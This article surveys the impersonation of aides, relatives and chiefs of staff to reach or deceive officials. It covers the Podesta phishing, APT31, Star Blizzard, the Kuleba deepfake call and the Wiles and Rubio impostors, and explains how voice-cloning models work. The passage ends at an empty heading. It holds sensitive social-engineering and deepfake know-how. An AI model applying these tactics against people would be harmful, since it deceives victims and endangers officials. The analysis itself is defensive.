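# Impersonation of trusted intermediaries to influence or compromise decision-makers

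## Why attackers approach the people around an official

Ministers, legislators, heads of government and other officials deal with the world largely through other people. Aides manage their schedules, relatives and old friends have their private numbers, and donors and colleagues get their calls returned. Someone who wants a decision, document or meeting from an official can therefore manipulate these intermediaries or impersonate one. This is a form of social engineering, which means deceiving people rather than breaking into machines. It is much older than computers, but email, messaging apps and voice-cloning software have made it easier.

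An impersonator can reach a head of government with little more than text messages. In the summer of 2026, Andy Burnham, who had become British prime minister on July 20, exchanged a few texts with someone he took for Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. According to The New York Times' *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump’s chief of staff* (2026), he quickly grew suspicious and reported the exchange to the security authorities. Burnham called it "a minimal exchange of information of zero consequence". Sam Blewett, the Politico reporter who broke the story, told NPR in an interview carried in New England Public Media's *British Prime Minister targeted by texting scam* (2026) that he had seen no evidence to support that description. The two sides never spoke, so a cloned voice played no part. A stolen phone apparently played no part either. A White House official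 quoted in NOTUS's *UK Prime Minister Texted With a Susie Wiles Impersonator* said the incident had nothing to do with any hack of Wiles's devices, though investigators had looked into such a hack the year before.

How the impostor got Burnham's number is not public, but getting it may not have been hard. After the story broke, Blewett searched for cabinet ministers' personal numbers and found the defence secretary's on a website in about twenty seconds.

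### What the people around an official have to offer

A message from Wiles matters because of whom she works for, and the same is true on a smaller scale of a message from a legislator's scheduler or a minister's spouse. There is experimental evidence on how much a relationship improves access to officials. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All the members had donated to political campaigns, but only some of the requests, chosen at random, mentioned this. The others described the members simply as constituents. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when the request mentioned donations. The donors were real, but the offices were responding to a claim in a meeting request, which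 an impostor could also make.

The effect may not hold everywhere. For *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five US states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. Handing over public records is a different favour from giving up an hour of a senior official's time, so both results can be right.

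Intermediaries can also vouch for a stranger. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) warned that people posing as senior officials had targeted officials' relatives and personal acquaintances, and had asked some victims to introduce them to an acquaintance. Such an introduction is useful to an attacker because it comes from a real friend, so the recipient has little reason to examine the message.

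Attackers also approach aides for the information they hold, some of which they may keep on personal devices and accounts. Schuman, Wong and Vitka (2026) told Congress in *Testimony Before the House Appropriations Subcommittee on the Legislative Branch* that staff know an office's political strategy and sensitive correspondence, and that they may use personal phones and accounts for work messages, scheduling and documents, especially when travelling. Even a personal account with nothing secret in it can help an attacker work out who talks to whom. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre lists political staffers among high-risk individuals, and its *Cyber security for high-risk individuals* (2024) says that attackers may see personal accounts and devices as "easier" targets. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Cyber security guidance for high-profile individuals*, tells readers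 to expect no distinction between their work and private lives.

Government security support has tended to cover only officials' government devices. In a letter to fellow senators, Wyden (2025) wrote that senators commonly used campaign phones for official business, but that rules barred the Senate's security office, the Sergeant at Arms, from helping to secure campaign and personal phones and accounts. Congress had already acted to protect the personal devices of staff at the State Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

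In *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway* (2026), the Sergeant at Arms reported that by April 2026 her office was offering senators, their spouses, relatives living with them and Senate staff a service that finds their addresses and phone numbers online and asks websites to remove them. One stated purpose is to make impersonation harder. This helps the right people, but removing a phone number from a data broker's site does not secure the phone. On the House side, Schuman and colleagues were still asking for basic help for staff, such as password managers and hardware security keys, and called the gap an "underserved vulnerability".

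### Three routes, three trust signals

An attacker can pose as the official and contact an intermediary, relying on the official's rank to gain trust. A junior aide does not like to question the boss, and a donor or business figure may be flattered to hear from a cabinet member. This should work better on people who know the official mainly by reputation than on a spouse or long-serving aide, who will notice an odd phrase or a question whose answer the official already knows.

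An attacker can also pose as the intermediary to target the official, as in Burnham's case, or someone else who knows that the intermediary has influence with the official. This works because people lower their guard for a friend and assume that a chief of staff speaks for the president. Britain's National Protective Security Authority warns high-risk individuals in *How could you be targeted online* that hostile actors may impersonate friends, relatives or authority figures to gain their trust.

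In an account takeover, the attacker gains control of, or hidden access to, a real email or messaging account and exploits the trust people place in that channel. A message sent from the account may appear below years of genuine conversation, and checking the sender's details only makes it more convincing. The attacker may also read messages without sending any. Computer Weekly reported a British warning about hackers who trick people into linking their Signal accounts to a device the hackers control, which lets them read the messages. In a warning quoted in The Daily Wire, the FBI said that an attacker with access to an official's account can then use the contact details in it to target colleagues and associates.

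In practice, success through one of these routes can help an attacker use the others. The impostors in the FBI's 2025 alert, who posed as officials, also asked targets for an authentication code that would sync the target's contact list to the attacker's device, giving the attacker names for the next attempt.

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) divides trust signals more finely, into five categories: a familiar voice or face, institutional markers such as titles, details of current business, the apparent agreement of other people, and technical signs of authenticity. Ashraf applies the scheme to only one incident, a corporate fraud in Hong Kong, so it is a way to describe trust signals and not yet an empirical finding. It also has no obvious category for a genuine account controlled by an attacker, since the technical signs he discusses are mostly labels attached to media files.

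Attackers can use spear phishing in any of these routes. A spear-phishing message is written to deceive a particular person into giving up access, information or money. Vishing is phishing by phone call or voice message, with a real or synthetic voice. The FBI uses "vishing" more narrowly, for voice memos, and calls phishing by text message "smishing."

### How a cloned voice works

Voice cloning generates new speech that sounds like a particular person from a recording of that person, which can be short. *CuteTTS* (2026), which presents a compact speech generator, describes the task as using a brief sample to reproduce the voice of an "unseen speaker", meaning someone whose voice was not in the training data.

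A system that the company Zyphra released in November 2026 illustrates the process. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues trained it with reference clips of one to sixty seconds (*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026). One network, the speaker encoder, reduces a clip to a list of 192 numbers that describe what distinguishes the voice from others. A second network takes the list and any written text and produces a stream of audio codes, which a decoder turns into sound. Because the words come from the text and only the voice comes from the clip, the system can produce sentences unlike anything the speaker has ever said.

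The model runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Zyphra published the model's weights (its learned parameters), so anyone can run it without going through a company that might refuse.

On an automatic similarity score from 0 to 100, clones from Zyphra's model averaged 81.2 against the reference clips, higher than the 73.8 average for other real recordings of the same speakers. Some of that gap is probably an artefact, because Zyphra used the same scoring model in the last stage of training. The score also does not measure how many people the clones would fool.

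A recorded voice note is easier to fake than a live conversation because the sender writes the words in advance, has no deadline, and does not have to respond to anything. In a live conversation, the fake speech must arrive quickly enough to sound natural. It can be produced by generating each reply from text or by streaming voice conversion, which changes a speaker's voice while they talk and is the subject of *X-VC* (2026). Delay used to be a useful giveaway, and the FBI still lists lag on a call as a warning sign, but developers are working to remove it for ordinary reasons. *CuteTTS* reports a faster version of its model that cuts the average wait for the first sound by 23%.

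Knowing what to say is harder for the caller than sounding right. A voice model can reproduce a chief of staff's voice but not her knowledge, so an unexpected question about last week's meeting tests an impostor on a live call in a way that sending a voice note avoids.

### Measuring how far an attack got

Reports of these incidents tend to use one word, "targeted", for everything from an ignored text to a stolen fortune. A five-stage scale separates them:

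1. The attacker makes contact.
2. The target replies.
3. The attacker obtains access, information or money.
4. A false message reaches the decision-maker.
5. The decision-maker changes a decision because of it.

An attack doesn't have to go through every stage in order. Burnham's impostor wrote directly to the decision-maker, so the first contact already put a false message in front of him (stage four), and he replied. Whether the impostor learned anything useful depends on what "minimal" covers, and nothing public suggests that a British decision changed.

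Capture goes beyond stage five. It means lasting influence over a decision-maker's choices, so a single bad decision does not qualify.

Stolen money and data belong at stage three, however large the loss. In October 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reported an FBI warning about frauds around the US midterm elections. Such frauds benefit the attacker even if no official makes a decision. Stolen data is more ambiguous because a copied inbox can help someone write a much more convincing lie later. But that is only a reason to expect another attempt, which could still fail.

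If an official meets an impostor and later does what the impostor wanted, that doesn't prove the impostor caused it. Research on campaign money has struggled with the same problem for decades, because donors give to politicians who already agree with them, and a vote that follows a donation might have happened anyway. Kalla and Broockman got around this by randomising what congressional offices knew, but they measured meetings, not votes. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* points out that access has little value to an interest group except as a way to influence what officials do. Impostors are harder to study than donors, because a sensible impostor asks for something plausible, which the official might have granted anyway. Good evidence for stage five would include the official's position before the false message, a change after it, and some reason to rule out other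 causes.

But the public cases probably also over-represent failures, because a deception that works perfectly may never come to light.

### A model with invented numbers

A little arithmetic shows why the number of intermediaries matters. Suppose an attacker approaches *n* of them. The attacker deceives each one with probability *p*, and a deceived intermediary moves the official with probability *q*. Any single approach then succeeds with probability *pq* and fails with probability 1 − *pq*. If the approaches are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *pq*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

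1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*.

The chance of deceiving at least one intermediary, whatever the official then does, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With twenty intermediaries and made-up values for the rest:

| *p* (intermediary deceived) | *q* (official then moved) | At least one intermediary deceived | Official moved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 64% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| 5% | 2% | 64% | 2% |

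An attacker with a 5% chance of deceiving each person will still probably deceive someone in an office of twenty. Training that cuts *p* to 1% helps a great deal, but leaves a nearly one-in-five chance that someone falls for it. In the bottom row, the decision is equally well protected even though the intermediaries are no harder to fool, because the official is more careful about acting on what they pass along, for instance by confirming unusual requests through a channel known beforehand. That care doesn't help an aide who has lost an account or savings, so an office has reason both to make intermediaries harder to fool and to make the official more careful.

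Experiments have produced estimates of something like *p* for particular messages and groups of people. No comparable measurement exists for *q*, and 10% is a placeholder.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, and it can fail in either direction. Twenty aides in one office share the same training and blind spots, so in the extreme case a given message fools all of them or none. With *p* at 5% and *q* at 10%, the chance that anyone is fooled then drops from 64% to 5%, and the chance of influencing the official drops to about 4.4%, although a successful message would fool all twenty aides.

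Introductions, by contrast, raise the attacker's chance of success. Suppose the attacker approaches the twenty people in turn, and the first one deceived vouches for the attacker to those not yet approached, raising *p* for them from 5% to 20%. The chance of influencing the official at least once then rises from 9.5% to about 18%. The official's reactions are not independent either, because the official may take two donors repeating the same false story as confirmation.

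Warnings further reduce an attacker's chance of success, sometimes long after the incident that prompted them. Blewett thought the earlier trouble over Wiles's phone had made British officials suspicious of the messages to Burnham.

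## Phished aides, targeted spouses and false video calls, 2016 to 2024

Intelligence services reached politicians through their staff, spouses and friends for years before anyone could clone a voice on a laptop. Much of what the public knows about this comes from American indictments, which give dates and methods that victims rarely publish. Indictments are allegations, and prosecutors may never have to prove these in court because most of the accused worked for the Russian, Chinese or Iranian state.

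The table grades six operations by the furthest stage each one reached on the public evidence.

| Operation | Whom the attackers posed as | Furthest stage | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Podesta's email, 2016 | Google | 3 (emails stolen) | None known |
| APT31 and officials' spouses, 2018 | Journalists | 1 (contact) | None known |
| Star Blizzard in Britain, 2015 to 2023 | People the targets knew | 3 (documents stolen and leaked) | None known |
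| Trump campaign, 2024 | A former adviser, from the adviser's real account | Probably 1 for that message, 3 for the wider operation | None known |
| False Klitschko calls, 2022 | The mayor of Kyiv | 4 (mayors talked to the impostor) | Disputed |
| False Kuleba call, 2024 | A former Ukrainian foreign minister | 4 (a senator talked to the impostor) | Probable |

### John Podesta's email

On March 19, 2016, John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received what looked like a security alert from Google. It warned that someone in Ukraine had his password and linked to a page where he could change it. The page belonged to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), an indictment of twelve GRU officers. By March 21 the GRU had copied the contents of the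 account, more than 50,000 emails.

Podesta's chief of staff, Sara Latham, forwarded the alert to the campaign's help desk to check it. Charles Delavan replied 25 minutes later that it was "a legitimate email" and that Podesta had to change his password at once. Fortune (2016) pointed out in his defence that he also advised turning on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and included a link to Google's real security page. Somebody used the link in the original email anyway, and prosecutors did not identify who.

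Delavan later told The New York Times that he had known the email was a phishing attack and had made a typing error. According to Axios' *Go deeper* (2018), he meant to write "illegitimate". The blog emptywheel (2016) said in a headline that this detail "makes no sense", and the grammar gives some reason for doubt, because Delavan wrote "a legitimate email" and "illegitimate" would need "an". But even if Delavan knew the alert was fake, he might still have wanted Podesta to change his password on Google's own site, and he had supplied the link for doing that.

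Whatever he meant, Latham had sensibly asked someone competent, through a channel the attackers didn't control. His reply gave the wrong verdict but included a safe link, so the staff now had two links to choose from. Advice to ignore the email and go to Google directly would have protected the account whether the alert was real or fake, so a typo in the verdict would not have mattered.

The GRU posed as a company in that alert, which could have been sent to anyone with a Google account. Around April 6, it posed as a colleague instead. It created an email account in the name of a known campaign member, with one letter changed, and used it to write to the work accounts of more than thirty campaign employees. The message linked to what looked like a campaign document. Prosecutors did not say how many people clicked. One of the officers had also looked up two other targets on social media to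 see how they were connected to Clinton.

One employee's stolen password could lead attackers into more than one organisation, which made approaching many intermediaries more dangerous. On the same day, a worker at the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which supports the party's candidates for the House of Representatives, clicked a link in a phishing email and entered her password. Six days later the GRU used it to get into the committee's network. There it recorded the keystrokes of another employee, who had access to the computers of the Democratic National Committee, the party's governing body. The GRU had entered those computers by April 18 and had reached about 33 of them by June.

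In all, the GRU targeted more than 300 people connected with the campaign and the two committees. WikiLeaks, which appears in the indictment only as "Organization 1", published Podesta's emails in about 33 batches between October 7 and November 7, the last month before the election. The theft belongs at stage three, and neither it nor the releases needed AI. The releases were meant to influence voters, and whether they did is a separate question from whether a false message changed an official's decision.

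### Emails to officials' spouses

In an indictment unsealed in March 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the Chinese group security researchers call APT31 had sent thousands of emails since at least 2015 to officials, their relatives and their contacts. Most of the emails purported to come from prominent American journalists and carried excerpts from news stories. The group didn't need its targets to type a password or even reply. The indictment charged seven men with hacking on behalf of a provincial arm of China's Ministry of State Security, partly through a front company in Wuhan.

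Each email contained a hidden tracking link. Opening the email was enough to send the recipient's location, device details and IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection) to a server the group controlled. The group then used this information for more direct attacks, such as breaking into home routers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

Between June and September 2018 the group sent more than 10,000 of these emails to senior American officials and people around them. In August and September the recipients included the spouses of Justice Department leaders, White House officials and several senators. Prosecutors say the group wanted to collect the spouses' IP addresses and browser versions and to get into their home routers and other devices.

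This makes the spouses an unusual kind of intermediary, because the group wasn't trying to persuade them or use their names. A spouse usually shares a home network with the official, and nobody in government is responsible for securing it. Wyden complained about a gap in protection for senators' own personal devices, which suggests how exposed a senator's spouse would have been in 2018.

Prosecutors do not allege that the group broke into any spouse's router, so the public evidence supports only stage one. The attack may have gone further. A spouse who opened an email would have revealed device data even without replying, which would have moved the attack directly from stage one to a small success at stage three. With so many emails sent, it would be surprising if nobody opened one.

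The indictment also describes successes. By June 2022 the group was reading three personal email accounts of a former cabinet member. Between then and February 2023 it was also reading a personal account of a serving American ambassador in Southeast Asia. In 2019 it did impersonate people its targets might trust, by creating email accounts in the names of prominent Chinese dissidents and writing from them to other critics of the Chinese government. Prosecutors say this yielded information about the critics.

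The group also approached legislators abroad. In January 2021 it sent more than 1,000 emails to over 400 accounts linked to the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, an international network of politicians worried about Beijing's conduct. Forty-three of the accounts belonged to the British parliament. The group used a mass-mailing service and took much of its text from real news articles, so a language model could have improved the emails only slightly.

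### Familiar names in British inboxes

Russia's Star Blizzard, another hacking group, relied more on posing as its targets' acquaintances. On December 7, 2023, Britain attributed the group's work to Centre 18 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Leo Docherty, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the group had created false identities to impersonate legitimate contacts and compromise email accounts, DW reported. Its targets included a "significant" number of parliamentarians from several parties, according to The Independent. In an advisory, the NCSC (2023) listed politicians, academics, defence organisations and think tanks among the group's targets.

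American prosecutors described the same method in an indictment filed two days before Docherty spoke. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) accused the conspirators of using email accounts designed to look like the personal and work accounts of current and former employees of the military, the intelligence agencies and the departments of defence and energy. Posing as a former colleague is clever because former colleagues have a plausible reason to get in touch, and recipients don't expect them to write from an official address.

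The UK government's *UK exposes attempted Russian cyber interference in politics and democratic processes* lists what the group obtained. It stole documents on trade talks between Britain and the United States, which leaked before the 2019 general election. In 2018 it hacked the Institute for Statecraft, a think tank that worked against disinformation, and from December 2021 it had access to an account belonging to the institute's founder, Christopher Donnelly. Documents leaked in both cases. The government did not tie any of these thefts to a particular false contact, so it is unclear how much they depended on impersonation.

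David Cameron, then foreign secretary, said of the Russians behind the interference, "Despite their repeated efforts, they have failed." He can only have meant that they failed to change decisions or politics more broadly, because the same announcement confirmed thefts and leaks, which are stage three on the outcome scale. The government did not explain how it had measured the effect of leaking trade papers before an election, and it had an obvious reason not to tell Moscow that anything had worked.

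Nothing in the British or American accounts suggests that the group used AI. Its emails depended on knowing who its targets' colleagues were.

### A real account, borrowed for the Trump campaign

Star Blizzard imitated its targets' contacts, but in 2024 Iranian hackers used a real contact's account. Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) reports that a group run by the intelligence unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, sent a spear-phishing email in June to a high-ranking official of a presidential campaign. The email came from the compromised account of a former senior adviser, looked like a forwarded message and contained a link. Microsoft named neither the campaign nor the two people, and it did not report whether the official clicked the link.

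A careful reader can spot a look-alike address with one wrong letter, like the GRU's in 2016, but this address would have passed because it belonged to a real account that had been stolen. Just Security's *Summary of DOJ Indictment of Iranian 2024 Election Interference* describes this use of stolen accounts as "unfortunately common". Hackers used the method again on a larger scale in 2026, with messaging accounts as well as email.

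In September 2024 a grand jury indicted three IRGC employees. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for ‘Hack-and-Leak’ Operation* describes the wider operation. From about May, the hackers got into personal accounts of several people associated with one presidential campaign, including campaign officials, and stole internal documents and emails. Between June 27 and July 3 they emailed some of this material to three people they believed to be connected with the rival campaign, which was then still Joe Biden's. None of the three replied. From July 22 they offered journalists documents about potential vice-presidential candidates.

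Readers of the indictment disagree on whether the message from the adviser's account worked. CyberScoop's *U.S. government charges three Iranians in Trump campaign hack* reports that the hackers entered the account of "Victim 10", a "former, informal political consultant" to the candidate, and used it to compromise a campaign official's personal account. According to emptywheel's *Iranian Hackers Compromised Roger Stone’s Email* (2024), the hackers used the consultant's account on June 15 to target someone else on the campaign, but failed. On this reading, the vice-presidential documents came from a different person, "Victim 11", whose account the hackers held for two months.

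emptywheel's version fits better with earlier reporting. In CNN's *Suspected Iranian hackers breached Roger Stone’s personal email* (2024), a source described the hackers only as trying to break into the campaign official's account. If they failed, the borrowed account got the hackers no further than stage one, and the thefts that put the whole operation at stage three happened some other way.

The press identified the adviser as Roger Stone, a Republican operative and old associate of Donald Trump. CNN relied on several unnamed sources, and Stone's lawyer confirmed that Microsoft and the FBI had contacted him. Stone told The Washington Post, in remarks that The Daily Beast repeated, that the authorities had informed him that "a couple of my personal email accounts have been compromised". This is good evidence that someone broke into Stone's email. The inference that he is also the person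 in Microsoft's report and the indictment is strong, but neither document names him, and the labels "former senior advisor" and "informal political consultant" don't quite match. However, CyberScoop found that the circumstances of Victim 10 fit Stone's public statements.

The target of the June email is less certain. emptywheel thought it was probably Susie Wiles, who was then running Trump's campaign. Two years later, an impostor would use her name on Andy Burnham. In July 2025 the hackers claimed to hold about 100 gigabytes of emails from the accounts of Wiles, Stone and others, according to *Hackers Backed by Iran Claim to Have Stolen 100 GB of Emails* (Swindle, 2025). If the claim is true, someone got into Wiles's email at some point, but not necessarily through the message from Stone's account.

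The same hackers created fake accounts as well as stealing real ones. According to CyberScoop, they impersonated current and former officials and those officials' relatives, including the spouse of a sitting Supreme Court justice. The indictment does not name the spouse, but The Daily Beast, citing CNN, identified her as Ginni Thomas.

The stolen documents had little visible effect at first. Politico, The New York Times and The Washington Post all received some and, as of mid-September, had refused to reveal their contents, according to Fortune (2024). Independent reporter Ken Klippenstein published the first of them later that month. Voters could then read the material, but that isn't evidence that any decision-maker acted on a lie, and the documents were apparently genuine.

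According to prosecutors, the hackers also wanted information that could help Iran avenge Qasem Soleimani, the Iranian general whom the United States killed in 2020. They collected the travel and lodging details of a former official who had worked on Middle East policy at the time. This aim doesn't fit on the outcome scale, because a compromised inbox can put its owner in physical danger even if no policy changes.

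Microsoft's analysts, who were looking for AI in election operations that summer, believed that a network of Iranian-run fake news sites was using AI tools to rephrase articles copied from American publications. They also observed that many groups had tried AI content and then returned to simpler methods that had worked before. They reported no AI in the email to the campaign official, which used a stolen account to impersonate its owner, as a phone caller might use a cloned voice.

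### False counterparts on live calls

A live call is riskier for an impostor than an email, but it can give direct access to the decision-maker, and impostors often try to arrange one through staff. In 2018 someone posing as a Latvian diplomat contacted aides to Senator Jeanne Shaheen, asked about American sanctions on Russia and tried to arrange a phone call between her and Latvia's foreign minister. Punchbowl News' *Top senator targeted in sophisticated deepfake operation* cites this as a precedent for the later approach to Senator Ben Cardin.

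In June 2022 the mayors of several European capitals held video calls with a man they took for Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Franziska Giffey, then mayor of Berlin, became suspicious when he accused Ukrainian refugees of cheating the German welfare system and asked for help sending young men home to fight. José Luis Martínez-Almeida, the mayor of Madrid, also broke off his call. Michael Ludwig, the mayor of Vienna, finished his without noticing anything wrong and then publicised it.

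Giffey's office called the video a deepfake, meaning synthetic footage made to look like a real person. But reporters at *Kontraste*, a programme on the German public broadcaster ARD, found that images from the Berlin call matched an interview Klitschko had given a Ukrainian journalist that spring, and concluded that the caller had probably re-edited real footage. Two Russian pranksters known as Vovan and Lexus, who had fooled many politicians before, claimed responsibility.

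The matching images are good evidence of the picture's source. They don't completely rule out that software altered the mouth, but they remove the main reason to assume it. If *Kontraste* was right, a recycled interview and a confident speaker were enough to keep the mayors of major cities talking, and in Vienna to sustain an entire meeting. The calls reached stage four because each mayor heard the impostor's false claims directly. No mayor is known to have changed a policy because of them. The pranksters usually produced embarrassing recordings, and one unguarded answer was enough for that.

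The call two years later to Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, was harder to see through. On September 19, 2024, his office received an email from someone claiming to be Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. The email led to a Zoom meeting. Cardin and his staff had met Kuleba before, and the live connection was "consistent in appearance and sound to past encounters", according to a September 23 notice from the Senate's security office quoted in NBC News' *Sen. Ben Cardin says he was targeted by apparent deepfake call* (2024).

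The caller gave himself away when he began acting out of character and pressing for answers. He asked, "Do you support long range missiles into Russian territory?" and told Cardin that he needed to know. He also asked politically charged questions about the coming American election, which the security office thought were probably meant to bait Cardin into commenting on a candidate. Cardin and his staff ended the call and contacted the State Department, which confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

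That check settled the matter, but it came after the meeting. The office could have prevented the meeting by first asking the State Department, or by calling the Ukrainian embassy on a number it already had. Such callbacks have since become standard advice. Neither Cardin nor the Senate has disclosed what he answered before he hung up. The episode therefore counts as stage four, with no sign that it influenced a decision and no public evidence to show whether the caller learned anything useful.

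It is also unclear who was behind it. People briefed on the investigation told Punchbowl News that the questions suggested the Russian government could be responsible, and that the aim might have been propaganda, such as a clip of a powerful senator endorsing an escalation of the war. A separate alert to Senate offices warned of an "active social engineering campaign" in which people posing as representatives of foreign dignitaries requested official video calls in order to discredit the target and obtain information.

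The case that AI was used is stronger here than in Berlin, though nobody has published a recording or a forensic analysis. Punchbowl's sources believed that the caller had probably used AI to recreate Kuleba's voice. Senate Security wrote that the attempt stood out for its "technical sophistication and believability", but the published parts of its notice don't explain how it assessed the technology. The Klitschko affair is a reason to be careful with such first impressions, but old footage is poorly suited to a conversation with several people who have met the real person and are listening to the answers.

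In SecurityWeek's *Sophistication of AI-Backed Operation Targeting Senator Points to Future of Deepfake Schemes*, Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, said that combining live fake video with live fake audio had become easier in the preceding months. R. David Edelman, a former White House cyber official, was more struck by the preparation. The people behind the call knew that Cardin and Kuleba had a relationship, and how and when the two men might communicate.

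AI probably kept Cardin and his aides from recognising the impostor as a stranger, but it didn't help him behave like Kuleba. The impostor pushed the senator for a yes or no on missiles, which a diplomat who wanted to keep his friends in Washington would have avoided.

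## Impersonation of senior US officials in 2025

In the spring of 2025, someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, made much the same mistake as the false Kuleba. Some lawmakers grew suspicious because the impostor asked things about Trump that Wiles would have known already. By September, two more impersonations of senior Americans had become public, one of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and one of John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China. The FBI also warned in May and December about a wider campaign of messages from people posing as officials.

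### Susie Wiles's contacts

The Wall Street Journal first reported on May 29 that senators, governors, business executives and other well-known people had received texts and phone calls over several weeks from someone claiming to be Wiles. Wiles told associates that someone had hacked the contacts on her phone. According to The Standard's *US probes effort to impersonate White House Chief of Staff WSJ reports*, this was her personal phone, not her government one.

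A stolen contact list would explain how the impersonator had so many private numbers, but there is little public evidence of the theft. Trump told reporters that "they breached the phone", according to SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump’s Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*, but nobody explained how. Summarizing the Journal story a year later, NOTUS wrote that federal officials had informed Wiles of the hack, which would mean that investigators had found it. Other summaries of the story say that Wiles told her associates about the hack, and Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Officials Say Wiles Impersonation Raises Red Flag* (2025) said only that she believed it had happened.

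The thief may have stolen the contacts without touching the phone, since phones often copy contacts to an online account, where anyone who gets in can read them. Iranian hackers claimed in July 2025 to have emails from Wiles's accounts, so their operation against the Trump campaign is one conceivable source of the numbers, but no public evidence connects the two. FBI officials told the White House that they didn't believe a foreign nation was involved, according to a Journal passage quoted in Legal Insurrection's *FBI Investigating Scheme to Impersonate Trump’s Chief of Staff* (2025).

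Some people who took the calls heard a voice that sounded like Wiles's. The Journal reported that AI might have produced it. No recording or technical analysis seems to have come out since, so a person could have imitated her voice instead.

Salon (2025) reported that some recipients believed the messages were genuine, including one message in which the impostor asked for a list of people Trump could pardon. In another, the impostor asked for a cash transfer. The pardon request was cleverer, because a chief of staff might plausibly collect such names and many of Trump's allies would have had some to suggest. The impostor would also have learned from a list who was hoping for clemency and who was lobbying on their behalf. It is not publicly known whether anyone sent one.

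Wiles was a good person to impersonate because she is the president's intermediary. People who want something from Trump often need to go through her, so the impostor could use some of his authority without having to imitate one of the most familiar voices in the world. The impostor could collect information this way from people who want to please Trump, but would still need a real person to carry a false message to him. If a senator had drawn up a list of names and later mentioned it at the White House, the real Wiles would have said that she never asked for it.

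The people who saw through the impostor mostly noticed signs other than the voice. Krebs on Security (2025) quoted the Journal's list: the questions about Trump, the request for cash, broken grammar, a tone more formal than Wiles's own, and calls and texts that didn't come from her number. According to CBS News reporting relayed by Townhall, some recipients also became suspicious when the impostor asked to continue on another app, such as Telegram. A governor who had met Wiles twice could hardly have judged whether the messages were too formal for her. The list probably also reflects who was willing to talk, since people who were fooled had less reason to tell a reporter.

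The false messages reached stage four on the outcome scale, contact with decision-makers, because senators and governors hold public authority. Some of these officials apparently replied, since the impostor asked follow-up questions. There is no public evidence that anyone paid, changed a decision or passed anything false to Trump.

In mid-June, more than 140 Senate staffers attended an FBI briefing on securing their phones. Fear of physical attack probably increased turnout, because a gunman had just murdered the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband. Senator Ron Wyden complained to FBI Director Kash Patel that the briefing had offered little beyond basic tips. He wanted the FBI to recommend phone settings that protect against spyware, including spyware that requires no action by the phone's owner. Such settings might have protected Wiles's contacts, if the thief did take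 them from her phone, but they would not have helped a senator who received an ordinary text message from someone posing as Wiles, because that deception doesn't require spyware.

### A Signal account in Marco Rubio's name

The best evidence on the Rubio case is a cable that the State Department sent to all American diplomatic and consular posts. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes it. In mid-June 2025, an "unknown actor" created an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. Signal users choose their own display names, so the address didn't prove that the account was Rubio's, but it may have reassured people who had learned to check where an email comes from.

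The impostor contacted at least five people outside the department: three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress. AP's *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026) identified the member of Congress as a senator. At least two of the five received voicemails on Signal, and one received a text inviting them to talk there. There may have been more approaches, because the department could count only those it had heard about.

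A Signal message from Rubio was believable because he was known to use the app. In March, the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg had revealed that he had been in a Signal chat where Rubio, the vice president and other senior officials discussed plans to strike targets in Yemen. By leaving voicemails, the impostor also avoided having to speak with anyone live.

According to the cable, the impostor was "likely" using AI-generated messages to get information from the targets or access to their accounts. The department noted that the episode resembled the impersonations of other senior officials that the FBI had investigated in May. The impostor's only known request was the invitation to Signal, so the department's inference may rest largely on that resemblance. The quoted passages also don't explain how the department knew that AI had produced the messages. However, its experts had voicemails to examine,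 which gave them more to work with than people who remembered a phone call from someone impersonating Wiles.

The Rubio case also belongs at stage four if the voicemails reached their intended recipients, since all five were decision-makers. Placing it at the same stage as the call to Senator Cardin overstates its success, because Cardin spoke to an impostor in a live meeting, while nobody is known to have replied to the false Rubio.

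In the same cable, the department warned of a separate campaign that had begun in April. The hackers posed as an invented State Department official and sent meeting invitations to think-tank scholars, journalists, activists and dissidents based in Eastern Europe, and to former State Department officials. The invitation was a form of consent phishing, in which the attacker tricks a user into granting a malicious application access to an account and so needs no password. Anyone who linked the application to a personal Gmail account would "almost certainly" have given the hackers lasting access to its contents. Security companies attributed the campaign to hackers associated with the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Inventing an official has an advantage over impersonating Rubio, because no target knows how the invented person talks.

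### A draft bill from John Moolenaar

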